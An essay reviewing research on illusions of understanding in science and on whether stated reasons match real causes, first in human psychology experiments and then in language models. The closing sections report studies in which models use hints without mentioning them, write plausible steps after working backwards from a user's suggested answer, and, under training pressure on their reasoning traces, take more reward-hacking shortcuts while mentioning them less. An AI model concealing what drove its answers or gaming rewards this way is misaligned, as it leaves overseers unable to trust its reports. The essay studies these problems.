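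One reply is that explanations only end the search if people treat them as final. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, accepts that every explanation is incomplete and recommends treating each one as provisional. He thinks scientists can expose their illusions by stating their theories as formal models and preregistering their studies, which makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction. This advice is sensible for scientists but does little for everyday explanations, which people hardly ever write down or test.

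Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), who study how people comprehend texts, argue in *What Understanding Is For* that understanding should be judged by whether it is adequate for its purpose. On this view, stopping short of a complete explanation is not in itself a failure. It is fair to call someone's understanding partial if they use it for something it doesn't cover, but not merely because they lack a complete causal account, which nobody could ever have. They cite Jonas and Kording, who had complete access to a microprocessor's workings and still could not produce a satisfying account of it.

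The Nexus Principle in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* is less favorable to shallow explanations. It holds that understanding improves in proportion to how much explanatory information a person has, including how the different explanations relate to each other. The microprocessor example doesn't refute this, because a mass of measurements is not yet explanatory information. But the principle doesn't refute the argument that shallow explanations are useful either, because more understanding can always be better and still not be worth the effort of getting it.

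If we judge understanding by its purpose, people can choose purposes that suit what they already know. Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, warn that a whole field can do this. If psychologists spend decades finding reliable associations and rarely get further, they may come to think that understanding requires nothing more. Koralus and colleagues propose that a judgement should survive further relevant questions. Researchers should ask what would happen if they altered one part of the process, because the answer might change their minds. They don't have to rule out that a demon is deceiving them, since that doubt applies equally to everything.

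The two replies to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* are more similar than they seem. Motz and colleagues object when someone uses an explanation beyond its purpose, and Koralus and colleagues think illusions arise when people treat an answer to an easy question as an answer to a harder one. Both would accept a driver's rough explanation of why the car starts, but would object if the driver relied on it to repair the engine.

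### Useful economy or unnoticed deficit

Keil's experiments address only part of the third premise. To get detail when they need it, people have to know both whom to ask and when to ask. The studies of hunting dogs, cameras and magnets concern whom to ask. Keil says that knowing when to ask probably depends more on how well people judge their own understanding, and people in the experiments on zippers and helicopters judged theirs badly. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand a thing has no reason to consult an expert, however good they are at choosing one.

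People can overrate how well they understand cars and still call a mechanic, so the illusion of explanatory depth doesn't settle whether shallow explanations are useful. A better test would look at what people do. For example, drivers might know only that turning the key sends energy from the battery to a motor, which turns over the engine. In one case, they turn the key, nothing happens and the headlights are dim. Their sketch is enough to suggest a flat battery. In another case, the engine turns over normally but doesn't start, so the battery and motor are evidently working and the sketch doesn't help any further. The drivers can try a repair themselves or pay a small fee to ask a mechanic.

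If their shallow understanding is a useful way to save effort, they should mostly pay for help in the second case but not in the first. With the mechanic's help, they should also get nearly as many cars running as people who had studied engines, and spend less overall, counting study time as well as money. If it is a gap they haven't noticed, they should be about as willing to try the repair alone in both cases, and some will confidently replace a battery that works.

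Researchers could run a simpler version with questions. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and by how varied those questions are. Before answering, people could predict which questions they will get right. Someone who can answer only three out of twenty but knows which three is saving effort, while someone who can answer three but expects to answer fifteen has a gap in their understanding that they haven't noticed.

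Whether people find out that a shallow explanation is wrong probably depends on the subject. A driver who replaces the wrong part soon finds out, because the car still won't start. But a voter who is wrong about how a flat tax would affect government revenue may never find out, because many other things also affect revenue.

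## Evidence from scientists' own explanations

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that scientists usually understand less than they believe, even when the subject is simple. This would be true even though scientists should be more likely than voters to find out that an explanation is wrong. Scientists study a subject for years, test their ideas against data, and send their papers to reviewers who look for mistakes. The paper's main example is linear regression, a statistical method that most scientists learn as students.

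Linear regression finds the straight line that best predicts one measurement from another, such as the price of a steer from its weight. The usual method chooses the line y = ax + b that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the real values. Predicting with the line is easy, but working out why the two measurements go together is much harder. In 1886, for example, Simon Newcomb noted that people took more quinine in places with more fever, which didn't mean that quinine caused fever.

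### Family size in Canada

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found an example in Canadian data from 1971 to 1976. Both in Quebec and in the other provinces, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, but in Canada as a whole they had fewer.

| Language spoken at home | Children per family, Quebec | Children per family, other provinces | Share of families living in Quebec | Children per family, all of Canada |
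|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 85.3% | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 6.1% | 1.95 |

The figures for all of Canada are weighted averages, in which each region counts in proportion to the share of families living there:

French-speaking families: 85.3% × 1.80 + 14.7% × 2.14 = 1.54 + 0.31 = 1.85

English-speaking families: 6.1% × 1.64 + 93.9% × 1.97 = 0.10 + 1.85 = 1.95

Both English-speaking and French-speaking families were smaller in Quebec, where most French-speaking families lived. If 85.3% of English-speaking families had lived there too, and family sizes had stayed the same in each region, the national average for English-speaking families would have been 1.69, well below the French average.

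Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil think that such reversals are common and that people's trouble with them shows how hard regression is to understand. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, reply that the trouble comes from expecting regression to show which interpretation is right, not from the method being obscure. The national figure of 1.85 is the one to use when estimating how many children live in Canada's French-speaking homes, while the regional figures show whether French speakers have larger families than their English-speaking neighbours. Neither comparison shows that language affects family size, since the two groups may also differ in religion or income.

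A researcher who had only the national figures could not have discovered the reversal, however good their statistics. Huang (2026), in *Understanding as Designed Projection*, makes this point in general terms, using a result called the data processing inequality:

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the thing under study, Y is the data researchers recorded, and X̂ is any estimate they calculate from the data. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that analysis alone can't reveal more about X than the data contain. Huang therefore prefers to call scientists' understanding partial rather than illusory, but accepts that scientists may mistake the part they measured for the whole.

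### Lord's paradox

Experts still disagree about how to interpret an imaginary example that the statistician Frederic Lord described in 1967. A school weighs its students at the start and end of the year to see how its diet affects them. Individual students gain or lose weight, but the boys' average stays the same, and so does the girls'. One statistician concludes that there is no sign that the diet affected either sex. Another uses regression to compare boys and girls who started at the same weight, and concludes that the boys gained more.

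Suppose the boys average 70 kg and the girls 60 kg, and students who start above or below the average for their sex end up, on average, 60% as far from it. Boys who start at 65 kg are light for boys, so they finish at 67 kg on average. Girls who start at 65 kg are heavy for girls, so they finish at 63 kg on average. This is regression to the mean, and it makes the boys seem to have gained 4 kg more than the girls when we compare students who started at the same weight, even though neither group's average changed.

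Lord thought the conclusion about the boys was absurd, and he published a second paper in 1969 to say so because many readers had missed the point. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil agree, and they point out that the same method gives the opposite result if we start with the final weights. Among children who end the year at 65 kg, the boys began at 67 kg on average and the girls at 63 kg, so now the girls seem to have gained more.

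Many respected statisticians have nevertheless defended comparing students with equal starting weights. Kellen and Spektor think both statisticians may be right, because one describes how the groups changed and the other how boys and girls with the same starting weight differ at the end. They also object to regression to the mean as an explanation, since it describes a pattern in a group and not what happened to any particular student. A light boy might have gained weight because he was recovering from an illness. Also, in some distributions extreme measurements tend to be followed by even more extreme ones.

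The dispute is good evidence that experts can know exactly how to do a calculation and still disagree about what it means. It is weaker evidence of an illusion, because nobody measured how well the experts thought they understood the problem before they started arguing.

### Newton's dice

Isaac Newton once gave the right answer to a probability problem but a faulty explanation for it. In November 1693 the diarist Samuel Pepys asked him which of three bets was most likely to win: throwing at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve dice, or at least three sixes with eighteen dice. Pepys favoured the eighteen dice. *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) recounts that Newton correctly chose the six dice and calculated the exact chances for six and twelve.

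Newton also tried to explain the answer without calculation. He argued that a player with six dice wins whenever a six appears, while a player with twelve dice gets nothing for a single six. But the player with six dice can waste sixes too, because a second six in the same throw wins nothing extra, and about 40% of that player's winning throws contain at least two.

The explanation also never uses the fact that the dice are fair, so it should work equally well for weighted dice. But the table shows that if each die has a one in four chance of landing on six, the order of the bets reverses.

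| Bet | Chance of winning with fair dice | Chance of winning if a six comes up one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| At least one six with six dice | 66.5% | 82.2% |
| At least two sixes with twelve dice | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| At least three sixes with eighteen dice | 59.7% | 86.5% |

A better explanation starts from the average number of sixes. With fair dice, each bet requires the player to throw at least the average number, which is one six with six dice, two with twelve and three with eighteen. Stigler shows that the chance of doing this is roughly a half plus 0.4 times the chance of throwing exactly the average number. The chance of throwing exactly the average number falls from 40% with six dice to 30% with twelve and 25% with eighteen, so the bets get harder to win. With the weighted dice, six dice produce 1.5 sixes on average and twelve produce 3, so the player can win with fewer than the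 average number. Adding dice then makes the player less likely to fall short.

Mathematicians discussed Newton's letters many times, but Stigler found no sign that anyone had noticed the error before him. According to *On an identity by Chaundy and Bullard. II. More history* (2012), Chaundy and Bullard even proved that the bets also get steadily harder for fair dice with any number of faces. Stigler suggests that some readers may have skimmed the old-fashioned language, and that others may have trusted the explanation because it came from Newton and the numbers were right.

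Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil conclude more generally that a model which predicts well can also seem to explain well. Kellen and Spektor give little weight to a single puzzle, and think we can see Newton's attempt as the first step in a normal process of proposing and repairing arguments. But Newton repeated his argument at greater length in his last letter, after he had done the calculation, and nobody repaired it for three centuries. The episode shows that a correct answer can keep people from scrutinizing a bad explanation, though not how often this happens.

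### Progress with partial understanding

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil don't think scientists should wait for complete understanding. People in the ancient world split rock with wooden wedges that swelled when wet, and knew little more about the process than that. Newton's account of gravity worked extremely well for over 200 years before Einstein refined it. Even a mistaken belief can help if it leads a scientist to design a study badly and the study produces a surprising result.

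Aircraft wings are a more disputed example. Engineers have mathematical models of wings that work well, but some people who develop the models admit they can't fully explain them. Other experts reply that the equations of fluid dynamics already explain them. Whoever is right, manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than relying on the equations alone.

Partial understanding has also slowed science or done harm. Experts blamed ulcers on eating habits, genetics or stress until researchers discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982. Geologists dismissed continental drift for decades after a meteorologist proposed it around 1910. People introduced cane toads to Australia to control beetles, but the toads multiplied and became a serious problem.

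The essay's cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they can't show whether partial understanding helps more often than it hinders. They do suggest that it matters whether people can easily check an idea before relying on it. A badly designed wing can fail in a wind tunnel, but nobody could easily remove the toads once they had spread.

### Incomplete, mistaken or illusory

Most of the published replies agree that scientists' understanding is incomplete, but many object to calling it an illusion. Motz and colleagues judge understanding by its purpose. They would ask whether a statistician understands what regression can provide, given certain assumptions, for the task at hand, rather than whether the statistician understands regression in general. For example, someone who only wants to predict the price of a steer can do so without having heard of Lord's paradox.

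Motz and colleagues also reinterpret the essay's example of monarch butterflies, which migrate thousands of miles over four generations. One scientist might study why the journey takes several generations, another what cues the butterflies follow, another how information about the destination passes between generations, and another the molecules involved. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil call each account incomplete. Motz and colleagues reply that the scientists have different purposes, and that their accounts don't need to add up to a single complete one.

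Heck would reserve the word "illusion" for scientists who ignore evidence against their explanations or don't realise how little those explanations cover. He is also more hopeful about correcting mistakes, because scientists can often agree that an explanation is almost certainly wrong even when they can't agree on the best one. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* keeps the word but argues that illusions are a necessary part of any theory and become a problem only when scientists grow complacent. Myers and Chater go further than the essay by denying that understanding consists of inner theories.

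Kellen and Spektor raise a more basic objection, which is that they can find no difference in the essay between having an illusion and being wrong. There is a difference if an illusion means overestimating one's own understanding. A scientist who thinks a theory has a 30% chance of being true isn't under an illusion if it turns out to be false. Someone can also be right and still overestimate how well they understand the answer, as Newton apparently did. But Kellen and Spektor have a point about the evidence, because most of the essay's examples show that scientists were wrong without showing how well they thought they understood their subject.

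In *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026) argue that the essay is too vague about the word "illusion" and about regression to the mean, and that this vagueness may itself mislead readers. They explain regression with numbers instead. Suppose parents and their adult children both average 68.2 inches tall, with standard deviations of 2 inches for the parents and 2.8 for the children. If the correlation between their heights is 0.5, the slope of the regression line is 0.5 × 2.8/2, or 0.7. A parent who is 70.2 inches tall is one standard deviation above average, but the child's predicted height is 68.2 + (0.7 × 2), or 69.6 inches, which is only half a standard deviation above average.

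The example of chaos in Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil's essay is also imprecise. They ask readers to start with a fraction x, replace it with 3 × (1 − x), and keep repeating this, and they claim that nobody can predict the result many steps ahead. But the result is easy to predict, because each step triples the distance from 0.75 and switches to the other side of it. They may have meant 3x(1 − x), but that rule isn't chaotic either, since its results settle slowly towards two-thirds. Rules of this form become chaotic only when the multiplier is above about 3.57. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, and arguably supports it, because the example comes from a passage about how easily people get deductions wrong.

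Haaf and colleagues also dispute the idea that scientists stop looking for a better mathematical model once they have one that fits. Psychologists have argued for decades over small errors in the equations that describe how people improve with practice. Haaf and colleagues don't think scientists need to understand every tool completely, either. They describe five levels of understanding statistical software, from using it as a black box to being able to write it all from scratch. Most researchers can stop well short of the highest level if they know what the software assumes and when it is appropriate.

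### Whether scientific practice corrects the problem

An individual scientist's mistakes matter less if other scientists catch them. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* (Devezer and Buzbas, 2026) argues that the essay confuses the limits of individuals with failures of science as a whole. The histories of ulcers and continental drift partly support this argument, because scientists eventually corrected both mistakes. But the corrections took decades, and training doesn't fully protect even physicists from bad explanations when they have to answer quickly.

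In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski thinks that scientific practice can also make the illusion worse. Ylikoski notes that journals give detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists usually put their explanations in the discussion section, where editors often let them stay vague. Students mostly pick up how to judge explanations as they go along.

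Scientists also have a harder time judging explanations than the people who explained zippers did. Those people could compare their explanation with an expert's, but questions at the edge of research have no expert answer yet. Scientists often have to judge work in other fields, where they know little and must rely on reputation. Researchers in those fields have reasons to exaggerate how much they understand, such as winning respect. When scientists choose what to work on, they mostly judge how promising an explanation is, which is even harder than judging what it has achieved.

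Some of the training that makes people good scientists may mislead them about how much they understand. An economist may spend years learning to use a mathematical model of markets, and Ylikoski suggests that such people can confuse understanding the model with understanding what it represents. He thinks scientists may also confuse describing an event's causes with explaining it. They collect facts about what led up to the event, hoping to explain something, but don't specify what they are trying to explain. After so much work, they naturally want to feel that they have understood something.

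Scientists also have an incentive to draw strong conclusions. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil say reviewers and editors prefer such conclusions and may even demand them. They also note that scientists published about 3.3 million articles in 2022, so nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of the work they rely on. Scientists even forget the details of their own studies, and a few years later may remember little more than the conclusion.

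Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, think the practical question is how to organise science so that it works well despite these limits. They worry most about results that hold only in the laboratory. In their invented example, drivers in a simulator who look at their side mirrors more often have fewer crashes, but on a real road, drivers who looked even more often might miss a traffic sign. Bachmann and colleagues recommend that researchers work on practical problems with people from other fields, who will have left different things out of their own experiments. Haaf and colleagues also favour more varied teams, but warn that members may leave the understanding to one or two colleagues.

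Ylikoski recommends that scientists state their explanations more explicitly. They can write an explanation as a deductive argument, as Hempel required. Ylikoski doesn't think explanations have to be deductive arguments, but he expects that trying to write one will reveal hidden assumptions. Newton, for example, might have noticed that he never used the fairness of the dice. Scientists can also state which contrast they are explaining, because two scientists who seem to disagree may be explaining different things. In Lord's example, one would be explaining why the boys' average didn't change, and the other why a boy ended up heavier than a girl who started at the same weight. These suggestions are sensible, but a circular argument can still be a valid deduction, and scientists can fill the gaps in an explanation with vague terms.

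### What a controlled study would need

Almost all of this evidence comes from historical cases and invented examples. These show that scientists can misunderstand things, but not how often they do or whether training helps. Ylikoski presents his own suggestions as hypotheses and says he found little relevant research. Experts do show the illusion of explanatory depth, as Gaviria and Corredor note, but explaining something from an old degree course is different from explaining current research.

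A better study would recruit a random sample of working scientists and a comparison group of people with similar education in other subjects. Both groups would rate their understanding of everyday devices and of a statistical method, and the scientists would also rate their understanding of topics from their own research and from a neighbouring field. The researchers should specify which kind of understanding participants are rating, so that nobody confuses knowing how to run a regression with knowing what the result means. Some participants should give their ratings twice without explaining anything in between, because ratings can fall simply from being repeated.

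The study would also have to measure what people know, and could again ask them to predict their scores on a set of 20 questions. If a scientist predicts 16 and gets 11, and a comparison participant predicts 9 and gets 4, both have overestimated by 5. In this case, training would have increased knowledge without making people better at judging how much they know. The questions should include small changes to familiar problems, such as making Newton's dice unfair, because someone who has only memorised the standard answer will get these wrong. For topics at the edge of research, participants could predict the results of experiments that are finished but not yet published.

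Earlier experiments found that people's ratings fell by about half a standard deviation after they tried to explain something. If scientific training halved that drop, the groups would differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the study would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference might also arise because people who are good at judging their own understanding are more likely to become scientists, so it would be better to follow students through their training as well.

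Testing institutions would require a different experiment. Researchers could write papers that contain a faulty explanation, such as Newton's, and randomly assign reviewers to see either the usual discussion section or one that states every assumption and the exact contrast. If Ylikoski is right, reviewers who see the explicit version should find the fault more often. The papers should also include some sound explanations, to check whether the explicit version just makes reviewers more suspicious of everything.

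## Experiments that compare stated reasons with real causes, in people and in language models

Someone who explains a zipper badly can find the mistake by reading an expert's account, but no expert can say why a particular person preferred one flat to another, so listeners usually take that person's word for it. Readers may also take the reasons language models give for their answers at face value. Psychologists developed experiments decades ago to check people's stated reasons, and AI researchers now use much the same design to check those of models.

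### How the experiments work

1. Researchers pick something that might affect a decision, such as where an item lies on a table or a hint attached to an exam question.
2. They change it for some people, or in some runs of a model, and keep everything else the same.
3. They compare the decisions. If these differ reliably, the change had an effect.
4. They ask for reasons, or read the reasons already given, and check whether any of them mention the thing they changed.

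This gives four possible results.

| | The reasons mention it | The reasons leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| It affected the decision | Correct report | Missed cause |
| It had no effect | False report | Correct omission |

Comparing groups shows that the change affected some decisions, but usually not which ones. The experiments also test only the influences that researchers thought of changing, so stated reasons that pass the test may still leave out other influences.

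### Stockings, detergent and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They thought people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it. For example, a diner who says they liked a restaurant for its food may just be applying the idea that good food makes people like restaurants. Such explanations are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but they will be wrong when the real cause is implausible or hard to notice.

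In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked directly. The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the stockings.

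In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they could think of in various categories. Some of the pairs were meant to bring a particular answer to mind, such as "ocean-moon" for the detergent Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

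In an older experiment, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Before giving the hint, Maier had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

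People also reported influences that had no effect in Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments. In one, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it added to the emotional impact. Students whose extract left it out predicted nearly the same effect. This is good evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because students who read the description gave nearly the same wrong answer as students who could only guess.

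The researchers say they chose many of these situations because they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Critics also complained that the researchers never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests.

The detergent study also shows an effect on the group without showing which students were affected. If 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after memorising the words, about 10 of them would have said it anyway, and those 10 are right to leave the words out of their explanations. When asked directly, about a third of students said the words had probably affected them, but this doesn't show that they knew. For some answers, more than twice as many students reported being influenced as actually were, and for others nobody reported it.

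### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues wanted a method that could detect when individual people give reasons they couldn't have had, and the one they developed uses a card trick. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was extremely widely cited, but that no current programme of experiments was continuing its work.

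Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

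People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including swaps they identified later, they noticed no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations for swapped photographs were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their other explanations. Some mentioned features that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, someone who chose a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair.

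Such a reason can't have caused the choice, so it is much clearer evidence that people make up reasons than anything in the detergent study. But it doesn't show that people also make up their reasons when nobody swaps anything. Johansson and colleagues found that some people who missed the swap explained their choice by a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, even though the woman in the photograph in front of them wasn't smiling.

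*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges the idea that people are blind to the swaps. People may notice but say nothing, because they assume they pressed the wrong key or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. They pointed this out in 56% of cases. Afterwards, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked out an unswapped photograph. Their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

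The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original photographs. Participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Widening pupils don't prove that someone noticed a swap, since the body might react to a change the person never consciously notices. According to Johansson, interviews after the original experiment ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to speak up, but the British Psychological Society's report of this gives no figures. A thesis by Vogel at Lund University found that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it.

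People probably noticed many of the swaps they didn't mention, particularly with distinctive pictures, but not all of them. Whether or not they notice a swap, people find it easy to give reasons when asked. Of the ten people in the first 2025 experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight later said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. If they had noticed, as they claimed, they were knowingly justifying choices they hadn't made.

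### Asking better questions

Asking people how they chose, rather than why, may help them remember. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 people, but added a long interview after one of each person's three swapped choices. During the interview, the photograph lay face down. The interviewer asked the person to think back to the moment of choosing and describe it step by step, including which face they looked at first, what they looked at next, and what happened just before they decided. If the person drifted into general justifications, the interviewer brought them back to what they had done.

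The table compares this experiment with the others. The last column includes swaps that people identified only at the end, when experimenters questioned them or told them about the trick.

| Experiment | Pictures | Noticed at once and said so | Noticed at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, ordinary question | Faces | 10% | 33% |
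| Petitmengin and colleagues, guided interview | Faces | 32% | 80% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, first experiment | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, second experiment | Faces | 60% | 72% |

The guided interviews made a large difference, though they covered only about 25 swapped choices. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this couldn't have affected the results much, because the interviewer never suggested anything about the faces. A simpler worry is the length of the interviews, which lasted between 17 and 45 minutes. Anyone who spends that long recalling a face will remember it better, and so is more likely to notice a different one. People who remember which face they chose don't necessarily know what made them choose it.

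### Reporting how much each thing mattered

A more direct test compares people's reports with the pattern in their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each attribute.

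The researchers worked out the real weights by finding those that best accounted for the choices. In the simplest model, the value of a home is

value = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (w₉ × a₉)

where each a is the home's score on one attribute and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. Suppose one home scores 2 points higher for size and the other scores 3 points higher for its kitchen. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen a weight of 0.3 will prefer the larger home, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.3 × 3 is only 0.9. Someone who claims those weights but keeps choosing the better kitchen is mistaken about their own choices. Only 40% of people weighed everything in this way, so the researchers also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute.

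The weights people reported matched the weights they actually used well. Correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Reporting weights was easy for people who relied on a single attribute, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method of choosing, which between 35% and 47% identified completely correctly, compared with about 17% by chance.

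These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Senior faculty predicted 0.32.

Nisbett and Wilson might reply that anyone could guess that size and kitchens matter when choosing a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all the choices a person had made and paid them to work out the weights. These observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, but the people who had made the choices did better. Having a similar background to the person they were judging didn't help the observers. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that an outsider can't infer.

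The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies tested different kinds of influence under different conditions. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people could see and had good reason to consider, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson mostly tested influences that nobody would regard as a reason, such as the position of some stockings. People can apparently report quite accurately how much they cared about a kitchen without knowing that the order in which they saw the homes affected their choice.

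### Hints that models use but don't mention

To test a language model, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question. They might state that the user thinks the answer is C, or include what looks like a leaked answer key. If the model gave a different answer without the hint and now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

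*Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a reasoning trace before they answer. Three of the models mentioned hints in nearly all of their traces but hardly ever in their answers.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in the reasoning trace | Mentioned the hint in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
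| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These models almost never mention the hints in their answers, but they almost always do in their traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines this difference. The answers may leave out the hints partly for brevity, since a model answering an exam question may not have been told to say where its answer came from. But someone who asks for an answer with reasons would still get reasons that leave out the hint.

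The share of traces found to mention a hint depends heavily on the method used to judge them. When a Claude Sonnet model judged the traces in *Lie to Me*, it classed 69.7% as faithful. A second method, which combined keyword searches with other language models, gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints about what the user believed. These cases are probably harder to judge because a trace can mention the user's opinion without making clear that the opinion decided the answer. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

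Older models did much worse, though differences in the hints and graders make exact comparisons unwise. The best-known early result is from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled "A". The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever option was labelled A. This closely resembles the stockings study, where position also influenced people's choices despite being irrelevant.

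Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When the models used a hint, their reasoning traces mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Even a long chain of reasoning often left out the hint that had changed the answer.

Anthropic's study of addition, also from 2025, examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than changing the question and looking at the text. The researchers found that the model doesn't carry the 1, although it describes doing so when asked afterwards.

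The same researchers found a case in which the model wrote its steps before its answer, but the steps were still misleading. They gave the model a calculation too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer of 4. The last step was to multiply an unknown number by 5. The model wrote that the unknown number was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4. A reader who checked every later step would have found nothing wrong.

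### Training that acts on what a model writes

Training can change what a model mentions without improving its behaviour. Google found an example in a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning trace. The example concerns reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

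*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures for a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

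Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning about 89 and leaving about 11 unmentioned. If 26% more signs of hacking meant 26% more shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and leaving about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. Its use of telltale words fell by much more than a tenth, so the model probably also used fewer of them when it did discuss a shortcut.

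Google also did a comparable run in which the trace was hidden from whatever was scoring the model. The frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the trace caused the drop. Someone who read only the traces might have thought the drop meant that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

The result also limits what any test of hints can establish, because even if a model mentions hints often, further training could change that. Some models can also control their traces better than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but that nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to conceal anything.

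### How far the comparison holds

People and models leave out similar causes when they explain their answers. Neither is likely to cite an option's position as a reason for choosing it, and both can give fluent reasons that did not produce the answer. These similarities may have a common cause. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves with general theories about what causes what, and models learn to explain from text that people wrote using those theories. The addition example fits this well, because the model gave the explanation a person would have given.

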